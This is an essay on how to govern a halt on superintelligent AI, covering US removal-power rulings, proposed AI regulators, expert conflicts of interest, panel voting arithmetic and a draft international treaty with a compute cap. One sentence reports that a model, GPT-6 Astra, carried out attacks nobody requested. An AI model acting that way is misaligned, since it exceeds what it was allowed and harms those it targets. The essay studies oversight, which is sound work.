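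The Supreme Court dealt with commissions in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025, President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court held, six to three, that the FTC's removal protection violates the separation of powers. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the commission makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, all of which is executive work. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* as a protection for such agencies.

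The holding covers only the FTC, but the reasoning applies much more broadly. According to Roberts, an agency exercises executive power whenever it executes a congressional mandate against private parties. Ordering a company to stop training a model would clearly qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of commissions at will.

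### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Cook called the allegation a "manufactured pretext" for punishing her independence on interest rates, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook*.

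In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices refused to let the president's dismissal of Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook take effect while she challenged it. They held that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional, that courts can review the president's reasons, and that he must give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. They did not decide whether he had good cause, and he may try again to dismiss her after hearing her side.

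The majority relied on the history of the first two national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816, which were also largely free of presidential control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for similar precedents from the founding era before it lets Congress protect anyone else from removal. Such a precedent would be hard to find for an AI commission. Giving the job to the Federal Reserve would also be risky, because Roberts wrote in a footnote that the ruling does not suggest Congress could assign it powers remote from monetary policy.

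### What Congress could still protect

Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, as long as they exercise no executive power. A panel that tested AI systems and reported to Congress could probably have removal protection. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes close to this design, except that it puts the testing in the Energy Department and enforces its demands for access with daily fines. Imposing those fines would be executive work, so a protected panel might need someone else to impose them.

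Such a panel could not also make a finding that triggered an automatic halt. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Court considered a law that had the Comptroller General, whom only Congress can remove, calculate budget cuts the president then had to order. The Court held that calculating the cuts was an exercise of executive power, even though the Comptroller General only wrote a report. A report that forced the Commerce Secretary to halt a model would probably fail for the same reason.

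Expert members of a panel inside a department might keep some protection from dismissal if they are inferior officers. The Court has let Congress limit the dismissal of certain inferior officers, and *Slaughter* did not expressly address them. But the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling calls those older cases into question, along with the job protections of ordinary civil servants. Civil servants would run most of the tests, so losing their protection could matter as much as the commissioners losing theirs.

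Federal judges are the best-protected officials available because they have life tenure. Anthropic's draft bill requires a judge's approval before a suspension, which would protect a company from an arbitrary halt but would not make a department bring a case. Roberts placed the decision to sue at the core of executive authority, so Congress could hardly give it to anyone the president cannot dismiss.

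### The proposed bodies

ControlAI proposes a commission on the old model, citing the Securities and Exchange Commission. The president would nominate the commissioners and choose the chairman, and the Senate would confirm the nominees. Terms would be staggered, and no more than half plus one of the commissioners could come from any one party. ControlAI would place the agency outside the Commerce Department, though it accepts that Congress might leave the agency there. The proposal does not mention removal. The SEC's founding statute does not mention it either, although lawyers long assumed that its commissioners were protected.

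Staggered terms delay a political takeover only if members can finish them. Suppose the commission has five seats, one term ends each year, and a new president faces a majority of three from the other party. If he can't dismiss members at will, he must wait for one to three vacancies to win a majority, depending on whose terms end first. If he can, he can fire all three on his first day. The party limit restricts whom he may appoint, but he could leave the seats empty.

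The other bills never relied on removal protection, so *Slaughter* changes little for them. The Commerce Secretary appoints the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary and could normally dismiss that official, because the power to appoint includes the power to dismiss unless a statute provides otherwise. The president can dismiss the Secretary. The private inspectors who refer dangerous models are harder to remove because they are not government employees, but they need a licence from the Under Secretary. The Sanders–Casar department would be a cabinet-level agency, according to ExecutiveGov, so the president could dismiss its secretary at any time.

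| Body | Leadership | Who could dismiss the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's commission | Several commissioners with staggered terms | The president, probably at will |
| FRONTIER Act office | Under Secretary, below the Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss |
| Sanders–Casar department | Cabinet secretary | The president, at will |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Director within the Commerce Department | The department's leadership |
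| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton | The president, at will |

### The bodies that exist now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the federal government's main civilian group for testing frontier models. The department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its first director left in February 2025, soon after the change of president, and in June the Commerce Secretary renamed it and put more weight on innovation and competitiveness in its mission. He could do this without asking Congress because the department had created the institute without a statute, and a later secretary could close it as easily for the same reason.

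The Super Intelligence Force is newer and closer to the president. Trump announced on 4 October 2026 that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead it. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the federal government should play. It must also recommend how the government could respond better to incidents under its existing powers.

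Nobody has given the force the power to declare a system superintelligent or to halt one. Such a power would fit poorly with its purpose, since Trump wants it to ensure that America continues to lead. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Clayton had already rejected a pause in September, arguing that other countries would carry on.

The other members named in that report are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel director Scott Kupor, and Pentagon research chief Emil Michael. Only Ferguson's post had statutory removal protection, which *Slaughter* abolished. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The president cannot fire the vice president but can remove him from a task force. Roberts made the same point in *Slaughter*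 about an early national debt commission that included the vice president.

### Two dismissals in June 2025

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. He said conflicts of interest had damaged public trust in it. Within two days he named eight replacements, several of whom had criticised vaccines or vaccination policy. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus.

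The committee's members had four-year terms but no effective protection from dismissal. Medical groups have sued over the replacements, arguing that they violate a federal law requiring advisory committees to be fairly balanced in their points of view. At best, such a rule limits whom a minister may appoint, but it does not reinstate the people he dismissed.

Kennedy then came into conflict with Susan Monarez, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who had to approve the committee's advice. The White House fired her in August 2025, less than a month after she took office. She told senators that Kennedy had wanted her to promise in advance to approve the committee's recommendations, which he denied. If her account is right, Kennedy used the threat of dismissal to seek a decision before anyone had seen the evidence.

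The nuclear regulator is a closer parallel to AI because it is a commission much like the one ControlAI proposes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three can belong to one party, and the law allows their dismissal only for the three causes in Humphrey's case. In May 2025 Trump ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, partly because AI data centres need electricity. On 13 June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, in a short email that gave no cause.

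Hanson lost his post a year before *Slaughter*, while the statute still nominally protected him. Cook kept hers because a judge ordered it within weeks. Removal protection therefore does little unless a court enforces it quickly. Neither Hanson's dismissal nor the change of vaccine advisers proves that later decisions were wrong, but the remaining members and the replacements know what happened to their predecessors. In *Cook*, Roberts observed that a governor who feared dismissal on a pretext would consider that risk when voting.

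### The case against insulation

Supporters of presidential control argue that whoever makes a decision this large should answer to voters. A halt could destroy a company and deny the public the benefits of its model, and a refusal to halt could put everyone at risk. In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that voters need to know whom to blame, "and whom to fire". If five commissioners protected from removal made the decision, voters who disagreed could do nothing about it for years.

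Protection from removal may also keep officials in office who oppose their agency's work. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that Humphrey got his job through loyalty to the Republican Party and close connections with lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. The rule was meant to protect neutral experts, but it protected Humphrey, who had called the commission "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". Likewise, if a president who opposed any ban filled an AI commission, its members would stay in office even after voters elected a president who had promised one.

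An agency protected from removal can also persist in a mistake. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* gives the example of Leachco, a small Oklahoma company. A product safety commission pursued Leachco for four years over an alleged hazard, lost before its own judge, and erased his ruling when it dropped the case. The foundation has an interest in the story because Leachco was its client. Frontier developers can afford better lawyers than Leachco, but a start-up with one model might not survive a four-year case.

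The best argument for protecting the deciding body from political removal is an analogy with the Federal Reserve. Alexander Hamilton wanted a national bank under private direction so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". A president who lowers interest rates before an election gets the boom at once, and the inflation comes later. A president who lets a dangerous training run continue might enjoy the investment and rising share prices while leaving the danger to his successors. The dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why monetary policy agencies should be the only exception to the president's removal power. The majority based its answer on history, which gives no reason to think that AI needs independence less than monetary policy does.

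Accountability to voters is a stronger argument for letting the president control the halt decision than for letting the president control the finding, because voters do not benefit from a president who can change what the tests found. Voters also cannot punish the president for a decision they never hear about, or for one whose irreversible consequences come before the next election. Anyone who relies on voters to control the president should therefore want the experts' findings to be public.

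### Safeguards that work without secure tenure

**Published findings.** The law could require the panel to publish its conclusion when it sends it to the Secretary. If the president then dismissed the panel, the public would still know what it had found. Dangerous details could go to congressional committees in a sealed annex. The president could still dismiss the panel before it reported, so the law should also require it to announce when it opens a case and to publish interim results.

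*Slaughter* did not affect the general rules about how agencies must make decisions. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency that reverses its policy must explain itself in more detail if it now relies on facts that contradict its earlier findings. Suppose a panel finds that a model can carry out a month of AI research by itself, and three weeks later the members' replacements find that it cannot. The replacements would have to address the original tests, which would remain in the record, and a court could set aside a reversal that ignored them.

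**Funding.** ControlAI would finance its agency with fees from the companies it regulates, so that Congress or the White House could not defund it through the annual budget. This would not protect the agency from a hostile head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and in February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had chosen, declined to request the next instalment. An AI law could prevent this by making the payments automatic. It should also fix each company's fee in advance, because an agency paid for every model it cleared would lose money by ordering a halt.

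**Duties that courts can enforce.** Courts normally let an agency decide whether to enforce a law, as the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Congress can narrow that discretion by writing "shall" instead of "may" and setting a deadline. A duty to publish a determination is easier to enforce than a duty to prosecute, because the president has broad discretion over prosecutions. Someone must also have the right to sue. A citizen who only shares the public's general fear of superintelligence would probably lack the personal injury that federal courts require. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a state made the federal government reconsider its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases, partly because the state was losing coastal land. A state might struggle to show a comparable injury before an AI catastrophe.

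**Voting rules.** The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission can act. For AI, the effect depends on what the commission is voting on. If halting a model takes four votes out of five, a president who opposes halts can dismiss two members and leave the seats empty. But if approving a training run takes four votes, those empty seats would block the run. He would have to find four people the Senate would confirm, and under ControlAI's party limit at least one would have to come from outside his party. Requiring four votes for approval would be the strongest of these safeguards against a president who wanted training to continue, although somebody might challenge the party limit in court. It would not stop a president from blocking a favoured company's rival, since he could prevent the commission from approving anything.

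**Parallel bodies.** After the federal government dismissed and replaced its vaccine experts, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii issued joint recommendations. The main association of health insurers promised that its members would cover, until the end of 2026, every vaccine that was recommended as of 1 September 2025. Doctors and insurers could still consult other experts because the evidence on vaccines is mostly public.

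A state panel could hire excellent scientists, but it could not test an unreleased model without access to it. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff no American president can dismiss, could report on GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks because it had access to the model before release, but it could not order OpenAI to stop. A state could restrict a model's sale within its borders, unless Congress overrode the state's law, but would have much less power over training elsewhere. For a parallel body to be useful, the law would have to make developers give it the same access they give the federal regulator.

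## Conflicts of interest and capture among the experts

Experts may favour the companies they judge even if no politician can dismiss them. Few people can test a frontier model competently, and many of them work for a frontier developer, own shares in one, depend on its grants or hope to join it. Others have publicly called for a halt to development. Experts in either group may want a particular answer before they see the evidence.

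### Money and conviction

Suppose a researcher kept 0.001% of OpenAI when she left the company. At the $840 billion valuation given in Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, her shares would be worth $8.4 million. If a halt halved the company's value, she would lose $4.2 million. A professor whose laboratory relies on free computing time from a developer has a similar but smaller stake, as does an evaluator who needs a developer's permission to see its next model. An expert with shares in a rival has the opposite interest, at least if the halt applies to only one company.

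A panel is captured when its judgement shifts towards the interests of those it regulates, which can happen without anyone being dishonest. An expert who hopes to work for OpenAI next year may find the company's explanation of an awkward test result more convincing than she should.

People who have campaigned for a halt have their reputations at stake. Someone who has warned about superintelligence for ten years would find it embarrassing to clear a system that later escaped, and his friends and donors would probably welcome a finding against it. He can't remove this conflict the way he could remove a financial one by selling shares. But his opinion may also come from studying the evidence, and nobody would bar a doctor from a tobacco panel for having concluded that smoking kills.

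American courts distinguish between holding a general view on policy and prejudging the facts of a particular case. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), a federal appeals court set aside an order because the commission's chairman had made a speech while the case was pending that might lead a disinterested observer to conclude he had already judged the facts. By that test, a panel member who had signed a general call for a ban could probably rule on GPT-6 Astra, but one who had already announced that Astra was or wasn't superintelligent probably could not.

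### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI panel

Microsoft and OpenAI have already planned to let an expert panel decide a similar question, whether OpenAI has reached AGI. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and obtained rights to its pre-AGI technology. Their contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

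At first, OpenAI's own board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat reported that the board consisted of the six directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and that any system they called AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licences. Fortune (2024) pointed out that such a decision would work to OpenAI's advantage. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission but no comparable duty to Microsoft, so Microsoft had little protection against an early declaration.

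*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on a later, undisclosed agreement from 2023. According to the report, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This made sense in a financial contract, because Microsoft would keep its rights until the technology could repay it, but it is a poor test of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a dull but popular product, or earn nothing from a brilliant system it kept to itself. And because the test was the ability to generate profits, someone would still have had to forecast them.

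The companies' leaders then disagreed about how close AGI was. Altman believed OpenAI would soon be able to declare it, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Futurism. Each man's opinion suited his company, though both may have been sincere.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a compromise, which OpenAI (2025) announced. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, although OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whether or not the panel verified AGI.

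Reuters puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at about 20%, so a verified declaration of AGI would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion for every $10 billion of later revenue. Microsoft would have recovered about $540 million of that indirectly through its stake of about 27% in OpenAI, for a net loss of about $1.46 billion. OpenAI may have had another reason to declare AGI, since part of Amazon's contribution to a later funding round reportedly could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI.

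The companies never published the definition and criteria the panel would use or the names of its members, as The Decoder complained in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*. The companies also didn't explain in their announcement who would appoint and pay the experts, how many had to agree, or what would happen if they were evenly split. So the "independent" experts could have been professors with no connection to either company, or consultants who had worked for both for years.

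The panel could also act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could reject a premature claim but couldn't find that OpenAI had reached AGI if OpenAI denied it. A law against superintelligence would need experts with the power to overrule such a denial, because a developer facing a ban would keep quiet. An expert who wanted to please OpenAI would lean toward "yes" under the contract, where the company stood to gain from that answer, but toward "no" under a ban.

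Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", but no formal declaration is known to have followed. In February 2026 a joint statement published by Microsoft confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Although the announcement doesn't mention the panel, Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause is dead, and the panel apparently never ruled on anything.

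Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after events such as hurricanes. Vague terms led to lawsuits, so issuers moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. OpenAI and Microsoft went further and replaced the trigger with a date and a cap. Legislators can't do that, because a ban has to identify the systems it covers. Reuters' comparison with purchases of companies that have experimental drugs suits a ban better. In these deals, part of the price often depends on whether the FDA approves the drug by a certain date. Buyer and seller both accept the FDA's decision, presumably because neither appoints or pays the individual reviewers, and the agency would have had to rule on the drug anyway.

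### Financial ties on drug committees

The FDA asks committees of outside doctors and scientists to vote on drugs. In a 2014 study, health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter compared 15,739 of these votes, cast by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011, with the members' financial interests. Members whose only ties were to the company behind the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of supporting a drug, the chances for these two groups would be 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

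Companies may prefer to hire doctors who already believe in their drugs, so the money may not have caused the difference. But the cause hardly matters to whoever chooses the panel, since the member leans towards the company either way.

The result for drug committee members with ties to several companies is less reassuring when applied to AI. A committee usually rules on one drug, and a competitor may gain if that drug fails. But if a finding of superintelligence led to a halt across the industry, it would hurt every frontier developer, so each tie an expert had to one of them would be another reason to vote against the finding.

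Conflicts of interest change the margin of a vote more often than its result. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of FDA drug advisory committees held between 2001 and 2004. They reported in 2006 that excluding members with conflicts would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would never have reversed the majority.

Advisers with ties to a manufacturer can decide a close vote. In February 2005, just after that period, 32 FDA advisers considered painkillers that appeared to cause heart attacks. They voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market and 17 to 13 that Bextra could stay on it. The New York Times then found that ten of the advisers had recent ties to the manufacturers, and that nine of those ten had voted for each drug. Without the ten, the committee would have rejected Vioxx by 14 to 8 and Bextra by 12 to 8. Bextra's maker withdrew it that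 April at the FDA's request, and Vioxx never returned to the market. Votes on whether an AI system is superintelligent may well be close too, because a regulator has little need for a panel when the answer is obvious.

Evidence about AI itself is thinner. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 experts about how the industry influences American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy and 10 the capture of academic research. These are informed opinions, not measurements of influence. Agenda-setting could easily affect an agency or panel, because AI companies wrote many of the tests and safety frameworks it would start from.

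In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at AI professors at four leading universities and reported that large technology companies had funded more than half of those whose funding sources they could establish. Such a grant doesn't prove that a professor is biased, but a rule excluding everyone who had ever received one would remove most of that group.

### Verifiers paid by the companies they check

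The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers retain private inspectors (IVOs), which normally means choosing and paying them. To limit the conflict of interest, the bill would require applicants for an IVO licence to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives. The regulations would also have to make IVOs report their sources of funding and audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts. Developers would need a separate annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A developer could pay that auditor, but neither could hold a financial interest in the other.

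Conflict-of-interest rules deal with shareholdings better than with fees. If only five companies were large enough to need an IVO, a verifier with one client would lose its whole income by offending that client. A self-audit is also a weak check, because the people who run it have the most to lose from what it finds.

Supporters answer that verifiers would compete to earn a good reputation with the government. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for this model, argues that licensed verifiers could keep improving their methods and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute.

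The revocation rule is a clever way to encourage verifiers to report faults candidly. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. But the threat of revocation works only if failures become visible and society survives them, which it might not if a verifier cleared an uncontrollable system.

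Competition can also make verifiers lenient if the companies being checked choose them. Before the 2008 crash, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could take their business to a more generous agency. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that needed pollution audits. Ordinarily each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was above it. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

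The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. An AI regulator could copy them all by charging developers a levy, assigning the verifiers itself and rerunning some of their tests. The reruns would be harder to interpret than repeat measurements of chimney smoke, because a model's score depends on how the test is set up, but the regulator could at least check whether a verifier had run its tests as described.

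Verifiers also take more care if someone can sue them. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a June 2026 discussion draft of the FRONTIER Act would have given IVOs a liability shield. The shield would have protected careless verifiers as well as honest ones from ruinous lawsuits.

California has a law with the same design. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists Fathom as the bill's source. In the early version described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have chosen private certifiers for renewable three-year terms and written conflict-of-interest rules for them. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. That presumption would have made a certificate worth a great deal of money and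 given developers a strong incentive to find the most lenient certifier.

The official digest of the final act, which became law on 9 September 2026, mentions no such presumption. The act gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating IVOs, and requires working groups to help identify standards. Designated verifiers would later report annually to the agency and the legislature. California therefore still has time to decide who assigns the verifiers and who pays them.

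### How nine votes add up

Appointing several experts is the usual protection against one expert's mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 why it helps. Suppose a panel has nine members, each of whom is right about a system 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. Adding the results for five, six, seven, eight and nine gives about 90%, so the majority is right considerably more often than any single member.

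The benefit depends on the voting rule and the members. In the table, a biased member always votes the same way regardless of the evidence, and each unbiased member is right 70% of the time.

| Panel of nine | Votes needed for a finding | Superintelligent systems found | Other systems wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unbiased | 5 | 90% | 10% |
| All unbiased | 7 | 46% | 0.4% |
| All unbiased | 3 | 99.6% | 54% |
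| Three always vote no | 5 | 42% | 1% |
| Three always vote yes | 5 | 99% | 58% |
| Three always vote no, three always vote yes | 5 | 78% | 22% |

If the law required seven votes to declare a system superintelligent, the panel would miss more than half of all superintelligent systems. If it instead required seven votes to clear a system, three votes would be enough to block it, and the panel would miss almost no superintelligent systems but would flag over half of the harmless ones. A supermajority rule is therefore another way to set the standard of proof, and legislators should choose it for that purpose.

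If three of the panel's nine members always sided with the developer, the share of superintelligent systems it identified would fall from 90% to 42%. If seven votes were required, it could never identify any, because only six votes would be available. Balancing the three with three members who always wanted a halt would help considerably, but the two groups' votes would cancel out, so the panel would do no better than its three unbiased members alone.

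A bias that all the members share is worse, because voting can't cancel it out. Suppose that a developer's flattering account of its tests misleads all nine members in a quarter of cases, and that each member is right about 93% of the time in the rest. Each would still be right about 70% of the time overall, but the majority would be right only about 75% of the time, compared with about 90% if their errors were independent. Adding a thousand more experts who believed the same account would not help. Members who come from the same few companies and use the same tests are likely to share many of their errors.

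### Rules for choosing the experts

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with the help of advisers who had seen it up close. When the advisers earned more if people guessed high, they suggested about $20 on average. When they also had to disclose this incentive, their suggestions rose to about $24, possibly because they felt people had been warned. People didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure is still useful if somebody acts on it, for instance by removing the conflicted panel member from the case.

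Selling the shares removes one conflict, but the tax bill may put people off. American law lets many federal officials defer the tax on gains when they must sell assets to avoid a conflict. It excludes a category of temporary staff that includes most part-time advisers, so an AI law should extend the deferral to panel members. The AI law might also have to make developers waive their restrictions on selling private shares.

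An expert's hope of a future job at a developer is harder to deal with than shares in one. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in 2016 that 15 of 26 cancer and blood-drug reviewers who had left the FDA went on to work or consult for drug companies. A cooling-off period, which bars a former panel member from joining a developer for a year or two, makes such a job less certain, but it also makes serving on the panel less attractive. If a researcher could earn $1 million a year more at a developer, a two-year bar would cost her $2 million, and the government is unlikely to compensate her.

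The prospect of an industry job doesn't always make officials lenient. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found signs that those who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skills. That incentive is weaker in AI, where a tester who stopped a model would be applying for jobs at the companies that develop the models.

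Random selection stops a minister or a company from choosing a panel to suit a particular case. But it can't make a biased pool neutral, and chance may produce an unbalanced panel. If 20 experts in a pool of 60 favour the developers, a random panel of nine will contain three of them on average, but they will have a majority in about 13% of draws. The law could avoid this by limiting how many members with each kind of tie may sit on one panel.

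Members should also vote before they know how the others have voted, which helps keep the votes independent, as Condorcet's calculation requires. The FDA's committees used to vote one after another, but the agency switched to simultaneous voting, after which each member's vote becomes public. Written dissents let the official and the courts see whether the minority objected to the evidence or only to the conclusion. A drawback of making votes public is that a future employer can read them too.

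The EU's AI Act combines several of these rules. Members of its scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to dangerous models, must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office must actively manage potential conflicts. Who can serve depends on how strictly the Office reads "any provider", since thousands of companies provide AI systems of some kind. A strict reading could exclude a professor who advises a maker of hospital software and has nothing to do with frontier models.

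Strict conflict-of-interest rules have created pressure for exceptions in the United States. In 2007 Congress made the FDA reduce the number of waivers it gave to advisers with conflicts. Officials complained that they couldn't fill seats, and Congress repealed that requirement in 2012.

Whether exclusion is worthwhile depends on how strong the bias is. Suppose the law excludes everyone with industry ties, and the nine remaining experts are each right only 60% of the time because they know less about frontier models. Their majority would recognise 73% of superintelligent systems, compared with 42% for the knowledgeable panel with three members who always vote no. But if those three were only mildly biased and recognised a superintelligent system half the time, the knowledgeable panel would recognise 80%. Exclusion therefore makes more sense for someone with millions of dollars in shares than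 for someone who once received a small grant.

The law can also use conflicted experts without giving them a vote. A developer's engineers could explain how the model works, and two teams of specialists could argue for and against calling it superintelligent, much as in the proposed science court. Bias does less harm in an advocate than in a judge, because everyone expects it and the other side has a reason to expose it. The voting members would then need to know enough to follow the argument, which is less than they would need to build or test a frontier model. More people without industry ties could therefore qualify, including statisticians, computer security specialists and retired researchers.

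## An international technical secretariat

A national regulator can halt training only within its own government's reach, however independent its experts are. A halt covering several countries would need a deciding body that rival governments accept, but each government would suspect its rivals' experts of serving their own countries.

Probably the most detailed plan for such a body comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The paper's definition covers any AI whose cognitive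 performance is so far above the human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

### Who decides under the MIRI draft

Article III sets up an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, and a Coalition Technical Body run by a Director-General. The Council needs consensus for any new decision, so either government can block one by disagreeing. The technical body's decisions stand unless a Council member vetoes them.

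| Decision | Who makes it | If the two governments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a medium-sized training run | American and Chinese inspectors on site | The run does not start |
| Pause a run that shows worrying behaviour | Technical body | Either government can veto the pause |
| Change the limits or technical definitions | Technical body | The old ones remain |
| Change the limits in an emergency | Director-General | The change lapses after 30 days |
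| Class research as banned | Technical body's research division | Either government can veto the ban |
| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | Council | No inspection |
| Find that a state broke the agreement | Council | No finding |
| Amend the agreement | Council | No amendment |

The Director-General would be harder to dismiss than most American officials, because neither government alone could recall him or her. But either could refuse to renew the four-year term. No clause exempts the emergency power from the general veto, so a government might be able to cancel an emergency change on its first day.

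An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives less power to any one government. It appears on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most questions by majority vote. A medium-sized training run may go ahead if the agency hasn't answered within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period any number of times. Majority voting would avoid most deadlocks, but the United States and China would be less likely to join a body that could outvote them.

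### A cap instead of a verdict

The MIRI draft doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular model is superintelligent. Articles II and IV forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both countries' inspectors. People may keep using existing models but may not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds these limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

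Inspectors would enforce the cap mainly by controlling chips. Article V requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at full speed, so the largest cluster exempt from monitoring would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they propose a cap on training compute because they think nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. The cap avoids arguments about harnesses, hidden abilities and the standard of proof, but it also forbids much harmless work. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and would have been illegal under the cap, although nobody thinks it is superintelligent.

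### The judgement that remains

Somebody still has to decide where to set the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a developer could do with about 1.2 × 10²² operations what now takes 10²⁴. The technical body would therefore have to keep testing permitted models, as Article XIII allows, and lower the cap if they became too capable, though either government could veto the change.

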